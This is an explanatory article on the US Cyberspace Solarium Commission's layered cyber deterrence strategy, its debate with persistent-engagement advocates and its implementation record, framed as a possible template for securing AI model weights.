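# The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's layered cyber deterrence as a template for AI security

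## What was the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and what was it asked to solve?

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission was a temporary US advisory body that drew up a national strategy against serious cyberattacks. Congress created it in August 2018. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin, co-chaired the commission, which published its main report on March 11, 2020. The strategy it proposed, layered cyber deterrence, combines three ways of discouraging attacks: shaping adversaries' behaviour, denying them benefits and imposing costs on them.

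The Commission spent about a year on a problem much like that of securing advanced AI. Companies that build the most capable models hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a foreign state that copied the weights could run the model. The government has a strong interest in preventing such a theft but does not own the networks where it would happen. Some proposals for AI security now cite the Commission, and others resemble its strategy without citing it.

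### The mandate and the members

Congress set up the Commission in section 1652 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, Public Law 115-232. The NDAA is the annual US defence bill, and legislators often attach other measures to it because it passes every year. Ben Sasse, a Republican senator from Nebraska, championed the provision that created the Commission, according to Defense One's *NDAA calls for cyber warfare strategy* (2018). Federal Times' *The US cyberspace commission is taking shape … slowly* reports his complaint that the country had no doctrine for when to attack and when to defend in cyberspace.

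The law directed the commissioners to "develop a consensus on a strategic approach" to defending the United States against "cyber attacks of significant consequences". In its final report, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) treated this as two questions: which strategy would defend the country against such attacks, and which policies and laws the strategy would need. In *Review of the Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, King, Gallagher and Inglis (2020) told a Senate subcommittee that they had always thought of Congress as their "customer" and had turned their 82 recommendations into 54 legislative proposals.

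Congress also named three options for the commissioners to examine, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020) lists as deterrence, norms-based regimes and persistent engagement. Norms are shared expectations among states about acceptable conduct. Persistent engagement is the doctrine that security in cyberspace comes from continuous operations against adversaries rather than from threats held in reserve. The commissioners could also consider other options.

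The Commission had 14 members. Four were serving legislators, one from the majority and one from the minority in each chamber. Another four were senior executive officials: the director of the FBI and the second-ranking officials for defence, homeland security and national intelligence. Congressional leaders picked the remaining six from outside government. They included Suzanne Spaulding, a former undersecretary at the Department of Homeland Security, and Chris Inglis, who later became National Cyber Director, a post the Commission had proposed. The law passed in August 2018, but King's office did not announce the co-chairs until the following May (Martin, 2019, *New Commission Established to Recommend on National Cyber Policy, Strategy*). The Commission could spend $4 million and borrowed staff from the agencies.

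Members of most blue-ribbon panels only advise, but some of the Commission's members could introduce the bills it proposed, and others would have to carry them out. The drawback was that four of the people judging existing policy were also helping to run it.

### Project Solarium

The Commission took its name and much of its method from a secret 1953 exercise. Joseph Stalin had died that March, and President Dwight Eisenhower wanted a long-term strategy towards the Soviet Union that the country could afford. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, conceived the exercise in the White House solarium. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023) describes how three task forces worked for six weeks in the basement of the National War College in Washington, each on a position assigned by the administration. George Kennan, the diplomat who had formulated containment, led the group that argued for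 continuing it. The second group, under Major General James McCormack, developed the idea of drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening a major American military response if Moscow crossed it. Vice Admiral Richard Connolly's group argued for rolling back Soviet gains by means that included covert and military action.

The task forces briefed Eisenhower and senior officials on July 16, 1953. They had to explain what their strategies would achieve and what they would cost. *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* records that Kennan's group estimated a long-run cost of about $40 billion a year and warned that the build-up would exceed current budget plans. In October the administration adopted NSC 162/2, the basis of what became known as the New Look. It kept containment and relied on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than large conventional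 forces, to deter the Soviet Union. According to the National Park Service, the number of American atomic weapons grew from about 1,000 in 1953 to more than 18,000 by the time Eisenhower left office.

The history of Project Solarium is less tidy than the contest, won by containment, that later admirers often describe. Eisenhower asked the three groups to combine their findings, but they largely resisted, and the council's planning staff had to do it. Several of the historians Hudson surveys think Eisenhower already knew roughly what policy he wanted and used the exercise to win his officials over to it. Gallagher, who later co-chaired the Commission, wrote one of the most detailed studies of the exercise. He located its value in "productive dissent", which slowed the decision down and exposed everyone's assumptions.

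### How the Commission copied it

The Commission set up three task forces, each to develop a different approach. One worked on denial and defence at home. Another worked on norms, which the United States would promote through its alliances, and on entanglement. Two states are entangled when they depend on each other so much that an attack would also hurt the attacker. The last worked on actively disrupting adversaries and imposing costs on them. These approaches differ slightly from the three in the statute, because the Commission made defence at home a separate option and combined persistent engagement with cost imposition.

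Each task force began with research, and over five months the staff and commissioners held more than 300 interviews and meetings, about two-thirds with industry and the rest with officials, academics, think tanks and international bodies. Each task force then wrote a report giving its own account of the core problem and how the United States could win. Outside red teams, whose job is to find weaknesses in a plan, criticised the reports, and the task forces revised them.

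The competitive event took place on October 25, 2019, at Fort McNair, the site of the original exercise. The organisers presented scenarios in which an attacker launched widespread cyber operations against a hypothetical country and its allies, striking political institutions, military forces, arms manufacturers, banks and critical infrastructure. Commissioners and red-team members questioned each task force on how its strategy would handle the crisis. The commissioners then formally assessed each strategy, and the staff tabulated their comments and used them to refine the recommendations.

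Unlike Eisenhower's exercise, which was secret and meant for a single decision-maker, the Commission worked largely in the open and for a legislature. It also kept all three approaches rather than choosing among them.

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who had served the Commission as a contributing expert, thought that this defeated the purpose of the exercise. Rovner (2020), in *Did the Cyberspace Solarium Commission Live Up to its Name?*, argued that the commissioners had dropped the contest between rival teams and produced a consensus list of reforms. "It is unclear what, if anything, it rejects," Rovner wrote of their report. Placing persistent engagement inside a deterrence strategy looked especially odd because advocates of that doctrine explicitly reject deterrence. Rovner found a closer model in the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001. King had made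 the same comparison at the launch, saying the aim was to be that commission "without 9/11".

The criticism seems fair about the result but somewhat harsh about the process. By the Commission's own account, the task forces worked separately and defended their strategies against the same scenarios. Congress had also asked for a consensus, which is hard to reconcile with choosing a single strategy, and Project Solarium itself ended by combining its teams' strategies. Rovner's point about money is harder to answer. Eisenhower's teams had to attach a budget to every proposal, on the assumption that limited resources would force trade-offs. The Commission recommended spending more and doing more. Anyone using its report as a template would have no comparable ranking of what to do first if funds ran short.

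### What the commissioners meant by deterrence

To deter someone is to persuade them not to act by convincing them that they would lose more than they gain. Suppose a bicycle is parked outside a railway station. A heavy lock deters thieves because cutting it takes time and tools, and a registered frame number deters them because it makes the bicycle harder to sell. Both are deterrence by denial, which makes an act less likely to succeed or less useful if it does. The prospect of a fine or a prison sentence is deterrence by punishment, which the Commission calls imposing costs. Punishment requires attribution, which here means establishing who took the bicycle. If people in the town agree that stealing bicycles is shameful, that norm adds a loss of reputation to any penalty from the court.

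A government may be convinced by secret intelligence that another state attacked it, but have no proof it can publish. That intelligence may be enough for a quiet response, but the government usually needs evidence it can show allies to persuade them to join in sanctions.

Denial is also ambiguous, because a defence can stop an attack without deterring the attacker. Martin Libicki, who teaches cybersecurity at the US Naval Academy, made this point in an interview for *Leaders Seek a Grand Strategy for Cybersecurity*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA. He argued that if a man in armour survives a sword stroke, the armour has done its job, but the swordsman still swung. Better defences can be well worth their price even if they deter no one, so evidence that they keep intruders out is not yet evidence of deterrence.

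The Commission named four conditions that successful deterrence typically requires. The deterring state must make clear what conduct it forbids and what the consequences will be. The penalty it threatens must outweigh what the target hopes to gain. The threat must be credible, so the state needs both the means and the political will to carry it out. The target also needs some assurance that it won't be penalized if it refrains.

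### Why nuclear deterrence was a poor guide

Cold War deterrence met these conditions reasonably well. A handful of governments had the weapons, and everyone could picture the penalty. Spaulding told AFCEA's reporter that nuclear deterrence is also "really binary", in that either you have deterred someone from using a nuclear weapon or you have not. But cyberattacks happen every day, and Spaulding did not expect any strategy to make attackers give them up. The Commission aimed to reduce their number and impact.

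Most of these attacks also fall well below the level of war. King and colleagues told the Senate that China's theft of intellectual property was costing non-Chinese firms more than $300 billion a year. Hackers with links to China had also taken millions of security-clearance forms from the US government's personnel office, whose staff discovered the breach in 2015. North Korea was earning an estimated $2 billion a year from cyber operations. None of these is an obvious reason to start a war, and an attacker who knows that has little to fear from a threat of war. The co-chairs therefore wrote about both catastrophe and "millions of daily intrusions", although Congress had asked only about attacks of significant consequences.

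King and colleagues also told the senators that the United States had so far deterred the largest attacks, those that would amount to an armed attack. That may be right, but it is hard to show. The Commission had pointed out that successful deterrence leaves nothing to observe, and that without good intelligence on an adversary's decisions, nobody can tell whether a threat worked or the adversary held back for other reasons.

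Deniability weakens the threat of punishment further. States conceal their operations, plant false clues and work through criminal gangs or activist hackers, and intelligence services reuse one another's malicious software. Mark Montgomery, the Commission's executive director, told AFCEA's reporter that this plausible deniability undermines the basic principles of Cold War deterrence. A government that needs months to identify an attacker, or that cannot publish its evidence, will struggle to convince anyone that it will retaliate swiftly. A government also has trouble advertising how it could retaliate, because a cyber weapon, unlike a missile, may stop working once the target learns of it and fixes the flaw it exploits.

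The last difficulty is that private companies own and operate roughly 85% of American critical infrastructure, a figure King and colleagues took from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. During the Cold War, the government owned the missiles and commanded the forces used for deterrence. In cyberspace, much of the work of denial falls to power companies, hospitals, banks and software makers, which answer to customers and shareholders and may spend less on defense than national security would justify. The commissioners concluded that the government could not defend the country alone, but they wanted to avoid imposing onerous regulation on companies.

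Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested policing as a better comparison than nuclear strategy. Police try to shift the incentives of a large and changing population of offenders, and people judge them by the crime rate, knowing it will never reach zero. By that standard, a cyber strategy can succeed even if attacks continue.

Congress did not renew the Commission, as Government Technology reported, and it closed after about two and a half years. Montgomery and the co-chairs continued its work through CSC 2.0, a smaller, privately funded project at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank. CSC 2.0 tracks how far the government has adopted the Commission's recommendations, including in FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025).

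## How is layered cyber deterrence supposed to prevent attacks?

Layered cyber deterrence tries to prevent attacks by making them less worthwhile for attackers in several ways at once. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission grouped its recommendations into six pillars. Five each serve one of the strategy's three layers, and the sixth, government reform, is the foundation for all three.

| Pillar | Layer | Example of a recommendation |
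|---|---|---|
| Reform the government's structure for cyberspace | Foundation for all three | A National Cyber Director in the White House |
| Strengthen norms and non-military tools | Shape behaviour | A cyber bureau in the State Department |
| Promote national resilience | Deny benefits | A plan for restarting the economy after a major attack |
| Reshape the cyber ecosystem | Deny benefits | Liability for known flaws that vendors leave unfixed |
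| Work jointly with the private sector | Deny benefits | A shared system for data on threats |
| Preserve and employ the military instrument | Impose costs | A review of whether the military has enough cyber forces |

The main argument for government reform was that it would let the government act faster. Many departments and congressional committees shared responsibility for cybersecurity, and no single official could reconcile their policies and budgets. A threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent if the agencies behind it need months to agree. Besides the director, the Commission wanted a cybersecurity committee in each chamber of Congress and more money and authority for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. Rovner doubted that another reorganisation would help, because cyber policy affects many areas, from commerce to civil liberties,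 and several departments had only recently set up new cyber offices.

### Shaping behaviour

States had already agreed on norms for cyberspace at the United Nations, but the Commission thought they were largely unenforced. In the first layer, the United States would build a coalition to enforce them. A government will expect a heavier penalty from a coalition than from the United States alone. Coalition members can also share the work of gathering intelligence, identifying attackers and responding. The Commission added that established norms are hard to change, which favours whoever sets them first.

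To build the coalition, the Commission asked Congress to create a State Department bureau led by an assistant secretary. It wanted faster legal assistance between countries and more FBI cyber attachés abroad, so that police could pursue hackers across borders. It also proposed developing norms sector by sector, starting with systems that many countries depend on, such as finance. Norms and entanglement support each other there, because a state that relies on international payments has its own reasons not to disrupt them.

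This layer also includes sanctions and criminal charges. Because both are penalties, it overlaps with the third layer, in which the Commission proposed to impose costs with "all instruments of power".

### Denying benefits

In June 2017 Russian operators released destructive malware called NotPetya in Ukraine. It exploited weaknesses in Windows computers that lacked security updates, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and FedEx's European subsidiary. Estimated losses ran as high as $10 billion. The malware also reached Rosneft, an oil company with links to the Kremlin. A threat against Moscow could at best have prevented the release. Fewer vulnerable computers would have slowed the spread whatever Moscow intended, and companies with tested recovery plans would probably have lost less.

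The second layer aims to make products safer and speed up recovery from attacks. For safer products, the Commission wanted Congress to hold the companies that assemble final hardware and software liable when attackers exploit a known, unpatched flaw. The liability would last as long as the company supported the product. For faster recovery, the Commission proposed Continuity of the Economy planning, inspired by Cold War plans for keeping the government running after a nuclear strike.

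The Commission also proposed that owners of "systemically important critical infrastructure", the companies whose failure would do the most damage, get the government's full support and in return meet stricter security requirements. It proposed a shared data system to let agencies and companies combine what they knew about threats.

These measures deter attackers only if they notice that success has become harder or less useful. The Commission expected better defences to make attackers spend more, give up secret access, or use expensive tools they would rather save. It thought denial was especially important against criminals and extremists.

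### Imposing costs and defending forward

In the third layer, the United States keeps the means to retaliate and makes clear that it will use them. The Commission recommended a review of the Cyber Mission Force, the military's teams for cyber operations. It also wanted the Pentagon to look for cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear control systems and other weapons, because a threat to retaliate isn't credible if the attacker can disable the weapons behind it. Finally, it called for a clear declaratory policy, meaning a public statement of how the government will respond to attacks.

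The Commission preferred to target the networks that adversaries use for their cyber campaigns, which often belong to governments or criminals, and did not want to threaten civilians. That restraint follows from international law, but it limits how severe the penalty can be. The Commission acknowledged that scholars disagree about whether cyber operations alone can do enough harm to deter attacks.

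Defend forward, the military practice of disrupting hostile cyber operations at their source, is part of this layer. The Department of Defense introduced it in its 2018 cyber strategy, and it covers hostile activity well below the level of war. Erica Lonergan, who led one of the Commission's task forces, explained in *Operationalizing Defend Forward* (2020) that a commander can't order a cyber strike on a target that nobody has studied. Operators first need to find a way in and build a tool that works, and either may be useless by the next day. Their routes also run through networks that belong to companies, allies or the adversary, because cyberspace has no equivalent of the high seas.

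Lonergan described two ways defending forward should change an adversary's behaviour. Disrupting its servers, tools and organisations raises its costs and forces it onto backup plans. Watching the adversary at close range also shows the United States what it is preparing, so officials can warn the likely victims. The Commission then widened the idea beyond the military. *Defend Forward as a Whole-of-Nation Effort* (Lonergan and Montgomery, 2020) included sanctions, law enforcement, diplomacy and help for private defenders. Defined this broadly, defend forward covers most of the strategy, which makes it harder to say what it adds to the three layers.

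### A simple model of the attacker's choice

A small model makes the logic easier to check. It is an illustration rather than anything the Commission published, and it uses invented numbers. An attack pays if

pB − C − qK > R

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the cost of the operation. If the attacker is punished, which has probability q, K is the size of the penalty. R is the value the attacker can expect from restraint.

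Denial lowers p by removing vulnerabilities, raises C by making attackers work harder, and lowers B when victims recover quickly. Imposing costs raises K, and also raises q if the government shows that it will act. Shaping behaviour can raise q and K, since allies help identify the attacker and add their own sanctions. It can also raise R by making cooperation more rewarding. Government reform mostly affects q. Defend forward can affect p and C because it disrupts operations, and q and K because it may also punish the people behind them.

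Suppose that B and K are both 100 and that R is 0.

| Situation | p | C | q | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Punishment twice as likely | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Better denial | 0.3 | 15 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Both | 0.3 | 15 | 0.2 | −5 |

Neither improvement alone is enough to make the attack not worthwhile, but the two together are. *Layered Cyber Deterrence* (Jensen 2020), by the Commission's lead writer, Benjamin Jensen, calls the actions in each layer "multiplicative", which is a stronger claim than this model supports. Here the effects add, because denial lowers the value of the attack by 25 and likelier punishment lowers it by 10, regardless of which comes first. Denial does reduce how likely punishment must be to deter the attack. The chance of punishment has to exceed 40% at the starting point, but only 15% after the improvement in denial.

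Deterrence can also be partial in the model. At the starting point, any attack the adversary values above 40 is worth launching. With both improvements, only attacks valued above about 117 are. This fits the Commission's aim of making attacks rarer and milder rather than ending them. It also implies that the attacks an adversary values most are the hardest to deter and require much stronger defences or much larger penalties.

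The model assumes a calculating attacker, and every term is the attacker's own estimate. Deterrence also requires credible threats and attribution good enough to act on. If officials identify the culprit half the time and punish 40% of those they identify, the probability of punishment, q, is 0.2. Perfect attribution would raise it only to 0.4 unless the government also became more willing to act.

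### The argument from constant contact

In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, reject deterrence for most of what happens in cyberspace. Harknett told C4ISRNET that he was "fighting a paradigm" (*Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm*, 2017). His and Fischerkeller's ideas helped shape the doctrine of persistent engagement at US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations.

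In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) started from the fact that networks connect rival states directly and keep them in constant contact. Those networks hold valuable secrets and always contain new weaknesses to exploit. No advantage lasts, because targets change and defenders repair flaws, so a state that waits to be attacked loses ground to rivals that keep probing.

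Threats held in reserve suit settings where adversaries can avoid contact. Two armies, for example, can face each other across a border for years without fighting, and each can treat the first shot as the act to deter. Fischerkeller (2017) argued in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* that deterrence aims to avoid operational contact, but the connectivity of cyberspace makes such contact inevitable. Lonergan accepted part of this reasoning, writing that cyber forces kept in reserve give the initiative to adversaries.

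In *Persistent Engagement and Cost Imposition*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020) argued that states use contact aggressively because they can make strategic gains while staying below the level that would justify an armed response. They concluded that planners should assume adversaries will keep acting whatever the penalties. In the model, R is then well below zero, because a state that holds back expects to fall behind. If R were −20, even the attack worth −5 would be better than doing nothing. With the improved defences, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 35%, rather than 15%, to deter the attack.

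Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, accepted that deterrence seems to prevent cyber operations equivalent to an armed attack. Below that level, they argued, the United States had already tried sanctions, indictments, public attribution and occasional cyber operations, and adversaries had carried on. To deter, a penalty has to outweigh the expected gain, and US responses, which Washington kept proportional and lawful, had not.

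They also disputed King's complaint that the country had no clear declaratory policy. They thought it had a consistent policy of deliberate ambiguity, in which officials reserved the right to respond when and how they chose. Citing Thomas Schelling, the Cold War deterrence theorist, they warned that such ambiguity invites small probes, which in cyberspace can add up to large gains.

This is a serious objection to relying on threats to deter everyday espionage and theft. The Commission's own executive director, Mark Montgomery, conceded much of the point in an interview for Risky.Biz's *Deterrence in cyberspace isn't working. What next?*, saying that Cyber Command's offensive strength seemed not to have dissuaded adversaries in the grey zone between peace and war. But constant contact better explains why some hostile activity will always continue than how much there will be or which targets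 it will hit. Two rivals in permanent contact may still leave each other's power grids alone. The Commission's strategy requires only that adversaries launch fewer and less severe attacks when they face harsher consequences, and the argument from constant contact doesn't rule that out.

### The Commission's reply

Jensen answered that advocates of persistent engagement treated cyber conflict too much as a contest between hackers. States also respond to intrusions with sanctions, indictments and threats of military force, so a strategy confined to cyber operations leaves out much of what might change an adversary's mind. Jensen also pointed to private ownership of infrastructure, arguing that a country can't go on the offensive unless its private networks are secure and it can restart its economy after a major attack. Layered cyber deterrence therefore puts more weight on defence than on what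 Jensen called the "false promise" of persistent offensive operations.

Fischerkeller (2020), in *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report and Persistent Engagement*, objected within two weeks that this was a caricature. The paper argued that persistent engagement was defensive in purpose and that its advocates had also called for a whole-nation effort. As evidence that persistent engagement worked, it cited three operations reported in the press. One protected the 2018 midterm elections, another disrupted Iran's ability to track ships after Iran attacked an American drone, and the third targeted Islamic State's media network.

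These examples do little to resolve the dispute. Fischerkeller describes them as ranging from competition short of armed conflict to armed conflict. He and Harknett accept that coercion has a place in crises and war, so only the election operation bears directly on their disagreement with the Commission. It may well have disrupted Russian operators at an important moment, but a successful disruption is weak evidence about whether an adversary will try again.

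The two camps were also closer than the exchange suggests. Harknett had written a short paper in 2016 calling for a cyber version of Project Solarium, and he later joined one of the Commission's red teams. Fischerkeller was a part-time senior adviser to the Commission. In *Progress Is the Promise in National Cybersecurity Strategy*, Harknett (2020) welcomed the Commission's work as compatible with persistent engagement. The Commission had itself written that defending forward "implies persistent engagement" with adversaries.

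### Does defend forward reconcile the two?

In day-to-day operations, Cyber Command uploads malware that it finds to VirusTotal, a website that helps defenders recognise malicious files. Fischerkeller and Harknett see this as seizing the initiative, because the attacker has to adapt its malware while defenders everywhere improve. The Commission can count the same uploads as denial, and they are useful whichever view is right.

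The accounts differ on why an operation works. Before the 2018 elections, Cyber Command reportedly broke into the networks of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread disinformation online, and let its staff know. Fischerkeller and Harknett argued that this produced security by unsettling the agency and making it focus on its own defences. In their view, any cost to Russia was a by-product, and the operation could work without changing Moscow's mind about interfering. Lonergan also expected defending forward to make attacks less effective, but wanted the accumulated costs to change adversaries' decisions too.

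This affects what counts as success. Fischerkeller and Harknett would judge the strategy by how long intruders stay in American infrastructure and whether their campaigns add up to a shift in national power. An advocate of deterrence would judge it by whether adversaries attempt fewer intrusions. A strategy that can be judged by either measure is hard to prove wrong. Rovner made a related complaint, that the third layer covers action both below and above the line of armed conflict. Most hostile activity in cyberspace is crime, propaganda or spying, which Rovner placed outside deterrence theory. Stretching the concept to cover these activities could weaken deterrence where it is most plausible, as in threats to retaliate for damaging attacks on critical infrastructure.

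A deeper conflict is that the Commission made reassurance for a state that refrains one of its four conditions for deterrence, whereas persistent engagement is continuous by design. Suppose that American operations impose a loss of 20 on a rival whether or not it attacks. In the last row of the table, the value of attacking falls from −5 to −25, but the value of restraint also falls, from 0 to −20. Attacking is still worse than restraint by 5, so the operations add nothing to deterrence. Losses deter a rival only to the extent that it can avoid them by holding back. Operations that spoil a particular attack can therefore deter, since they lower p or raise C for that attack alone, but general harassment of a rival's networks can't.

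The Commission saw part of this problem. It noted that the Pentagon's 2018 strategy lacked an explicit discussion of signalling, and it recommended combining operations with public statements, private diplomatic messages and hotlines, so that adversaries would know what the United States wanted them to stop. Lonergan and Montgomery explained that operations alone couldn't convey this, because research and war games had found them to be poor signals. Defend forward can be part of a deterrence strategy if the United States sends such messages and eases its operations when the adversary holds back. Otherwise it is closer to persistent engagement, which might still be worth doing, but for the disruption it causes rather than for deterrence.

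Even clear signals may fail if each side sees its own operations as legitimate and the other's as attacks. Fischerkeller and Harknett argued in 2018 that fears of uncontrolled escalation were unwarranted, and have since argued that rivals learn what the limits are through repeated contact. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), Healey and Snyder were sceptical, because the main powers don't agree on the rules and have few other channels for warning each other. For example, they cited American intelligence findings that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he blamed Washington for the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, and for the Olympic doping scandal. A leader who blames Washington for events like these may not recognise American restraint.

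## How much was adopted, and did it deter anyone?

Congress adopted many of the Commission's proposals within two years, partly because the Commission had draft bills ready and its four lawmakers could press colleagues to attach them to the NDAA. A separate bill on cyber exercises, for example, would have to compete for committee and floor time in both chambers, while the same text in the NDAA mainly has to avoid determined opposition.

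The method suited a long list of modest, separate measures, because if one met resistance, the others could go ahead and its supporters could try again the following year. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, Congress also required the Commission to review each year how far the government had carried out its recommendations. In the latest review, from October 2025, FDD traces the Commission's proposals to several laws.

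| Law | Examples of Commission proposals enacted |
|---|---|
| NDAA for fiscal year 2021 (Public Law 116-283) | A National Cyber Director (section 1752); subpoena power for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (section 1716); a Continuity of the Economy plan; a national cyber exercise every two years; a review of the Cyber Mission Force |
| Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (2021) | A fund for responding to major cyber incidents and recovering from them |
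| NDAA for fiscal year 2022 (Public Law 117-81) | CyberSentry, a voluntary programme that monitors infrastructure networks for threats |
| Incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure (2022) | A duty on operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA |
| NDAA for fiscal year 2023 | A basis in law for the State Department's cyber bureau |
| NDAA for fiscal year 2024 | A pilot programme for a civilian cyber reserve |

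The subpoena power is the best example of the method working. CISA can often see a vulnerable device online without knowing who owns it, and a subpoena lets it identify the owner. CISA has used the power to contact more than 3,000 organisations and help them take vulnerable industrial control devices off the internet.

Other laws have had less practical effect. FDD counts the incident-reporting law as fully implemented, but in October 2025, more than three years after Congress passed it, CISA was still working on the detailed rules. Jen Easterly, the agency's outgoing director, had warned that conflicts with existing reporting requirements could be a "recipe for dysfunction", and lawmakers had criticised the drafts as too broad. The Biden administration delivered the Continuity of the Economy plan in 2023, as the law required, but in FDD's view it largely dismissed Congress's worry that existing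 emergency planning was inadequate.

### The National Cyber Director

The National Cyber Director was the Commission's main answer to divided responsibility. Congress placed the office in the Executive Office of the President to oversee cybersecurity work across the agencies. Chris Inglis, one of the commissioners, was the first director. The Senate confirmed the third, Sean Cairncross, in August 2025, so the office has survived a change of administration.

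FDD judges that the office has been good at bringing agencies together and shaping strategy, but can't enforce decisions. The director may review agencies' cyber budgets but has no authority to align their spending, and can't resolve conflicts between the many sets of cybersecurity rules that infrastructure companies have to follow. In 2025, five years after Congress created the post, FDD's first recommendation was an executive order to strengthen the office's powers over policy, budgets and regulation.

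The director doesn't control the penalties either. Inglis told a House committee in November 2021 that the National Security Council was accountable for using diplomacy, intelligence, military resources and sanctions, according to *Cybersecurity*, a Congressional Research Service study (Jaikaran, 2022). The director can therefore speed up retaliation only by persuading the people who control those instruments.

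### Proposals that stalled

The Commission asked for a dedicated cybersecurity committee in each chamber of Congress, but FDD reports that Congress has "shown no appetite" for consolidating jurisdiction. The obvious explanation is that existing committees would lose some of their power. Having legislators as commissioners did little to help this proposal.

Liability for insecure products has also made little progress. Inglis's successor, Harry Coker, said in January 2025 that the office had prepared options on software liability for Congress and the new administration. That month President Biden ordered federal contractors to submit evidence that they had developed their software securely, but President Trump removed the requirement in June. Congress has passed neither of the national laws the Commission wanted on data privacy and on notifying consumers of breaches.

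The Commission's proposal to give owners of systemically important infrastructure support in return for stricter security was only partly adopted. In an April 2024 memorandum, the president told CISA to work with other agencies to identify the companies, but FDD had found no public update by October 2025. Funding for the shared threat data system was still uncertain. The White House proposed cutting $36.5 million from CISA's work on it, while House appropriators asked for regular briefings on how CISA would build it.

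Many of these proposals would have taken power from someone in Congress or imposed costs on companies. The incident-reporting law is a partial exception, since it passed even though it imposes a duty on companies, but the arguments over its rules suggest that the resistance moved to the rulemaking. A commission that relies on a defence bill to carry its proposals will tend to get only the uncontroversial ones adopted.

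### From steady progress to a reversal

FDD puts each recommendation in one of five categories. A recommendation is "implemented" if a law has passed, the president has issued an order or someone has taken other definitive action. It is "nearing implementation" if it is partly in force or has a clear path to approval, and "on track" if policymakers are considering it or there are measurable signs of progress. "Progress limited" means FDD knows of no action under way. "Significant barriers" means FDD expects no movement soon, though a crisis might change that.

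FDD publishes the results as percentages of the 82 recommendations in the March 2020 report. Converted into whole numbers, they are:

| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 18 | 25 | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Nearing implementation | 11 | 23 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| On track | 36 | 22 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Progress limited | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Significant barriers | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

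The share of recommendations implemented or nearly implemented rose from 35% in 2021 to 79% in 2024, then fell to 70%. The Commission made 116 recommendations, including those in its later white papers. FDD writes that more than three-quarters of these 116 are implemented or nearly so, but its chart shows 68%.

FDD attributes the reversal mostly to cuts in staff and money. CISA lost nearly a third of its workforce. Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in 'unprecedented setback'* (2025) reports that this loss was Mark Montgomery's greatest concern. The State Department's cyber bureau had been without a confirmed head since January 2025, and the administration had cancelled more than $175 million in cyber-related foreign aid. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced the closure of a centre that gave infrastructure owners monthly classified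 briefings. The administration also abolished the council that gave companies a legal framework for sharing information with the government, and FDD reports that infrastructure operators then reduced their contact with officials.

Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring. FDD downgraded the recommendation for the State Department's bureau from full to partial implementation because of the cuts, although the law establishing the bureau was still in force. Under the written definition, passing the law was enough for full implementation. The stricter test seems better, since an office needs staff to deter anyone, but it makes the earlier scores look too high. FDD also advocates for the programme it is grading, and Montgomery, the Commission's former executive director, co-wrote the 2025 review.

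### Which measures aimed at adversaries' decisions?

A government could adopt all of the Commission's recommendations and still deter no one. Jaikaran took a first step towards separating adoption from deterrence by sorting the 109 recommendations the Commission had made by then according to how they were supposed to work.

The study used the Defense Department's definitions of denial and deterrence. Denial means hindering an enemy's use of territory, personnel or facilities. Deterrence means preventing action through a credible threat of "unacceptable counteraction" and the belief that the harm from acting would outweigh the benefit. Jaikaran combined these categories with the Commission's August 2021 status report.

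| | Deny | Deter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 60 | 7 | 42 |
| Implemented | 11 | 0 | 10 |

The government had therefore implemented none of the seven recommendations that aimed only at deterrence. The "both" column in the study's full breakdown mistakenly adds up to 32 instead of 42, which leaves ten recommendations without a status, but the deterrence column adds up correctly.

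All seven came from the pillar on norms and non-military tools. They were the State Department bureau, stronger norms, work in international standards bodies, foreign assistance, confidence-building measures, sanctions and better attribution. Jaikaran suggested that denial had advanced further because it is more direct and Congress has more experience with it. The measures already enacted applied to people and organisations at home, which Congress can direct by law, for example by ordering CISA to run an exercise. Norms depend on acceptance by foreign governments such as China's, which Congress can't compel.

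The finding is easy to overstate. The Commission counts denial as a form of deterrence and gave it priority, whereas Jaikaran treats the two as separate and says only that denial may have a "secondary deterring effect". By the Commission's definition, Congress had started on deterrence by denial but neglected the layer that shapes behaviour. The seven measures also include foreign assistance and standards work, which are not threats. They might improve cooperation between allies, but they would change an attacker's calculation only indirectly.

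The count did not stay at zero for long. The State Department opened its bureau in April 2022, three months after the study appeared, and Congress then wrote it into law, although the later cuts undid some of that progress. In July 2025 a United Nations working group endorsed eight voluntary confidence-building measures and set up a permanent forum on state behaviour in cyberspace. The US government also kept imposing sanctions, including on a Chinese hacker and a company it linked to intrusions at the Treasury and at telecommunications firms.

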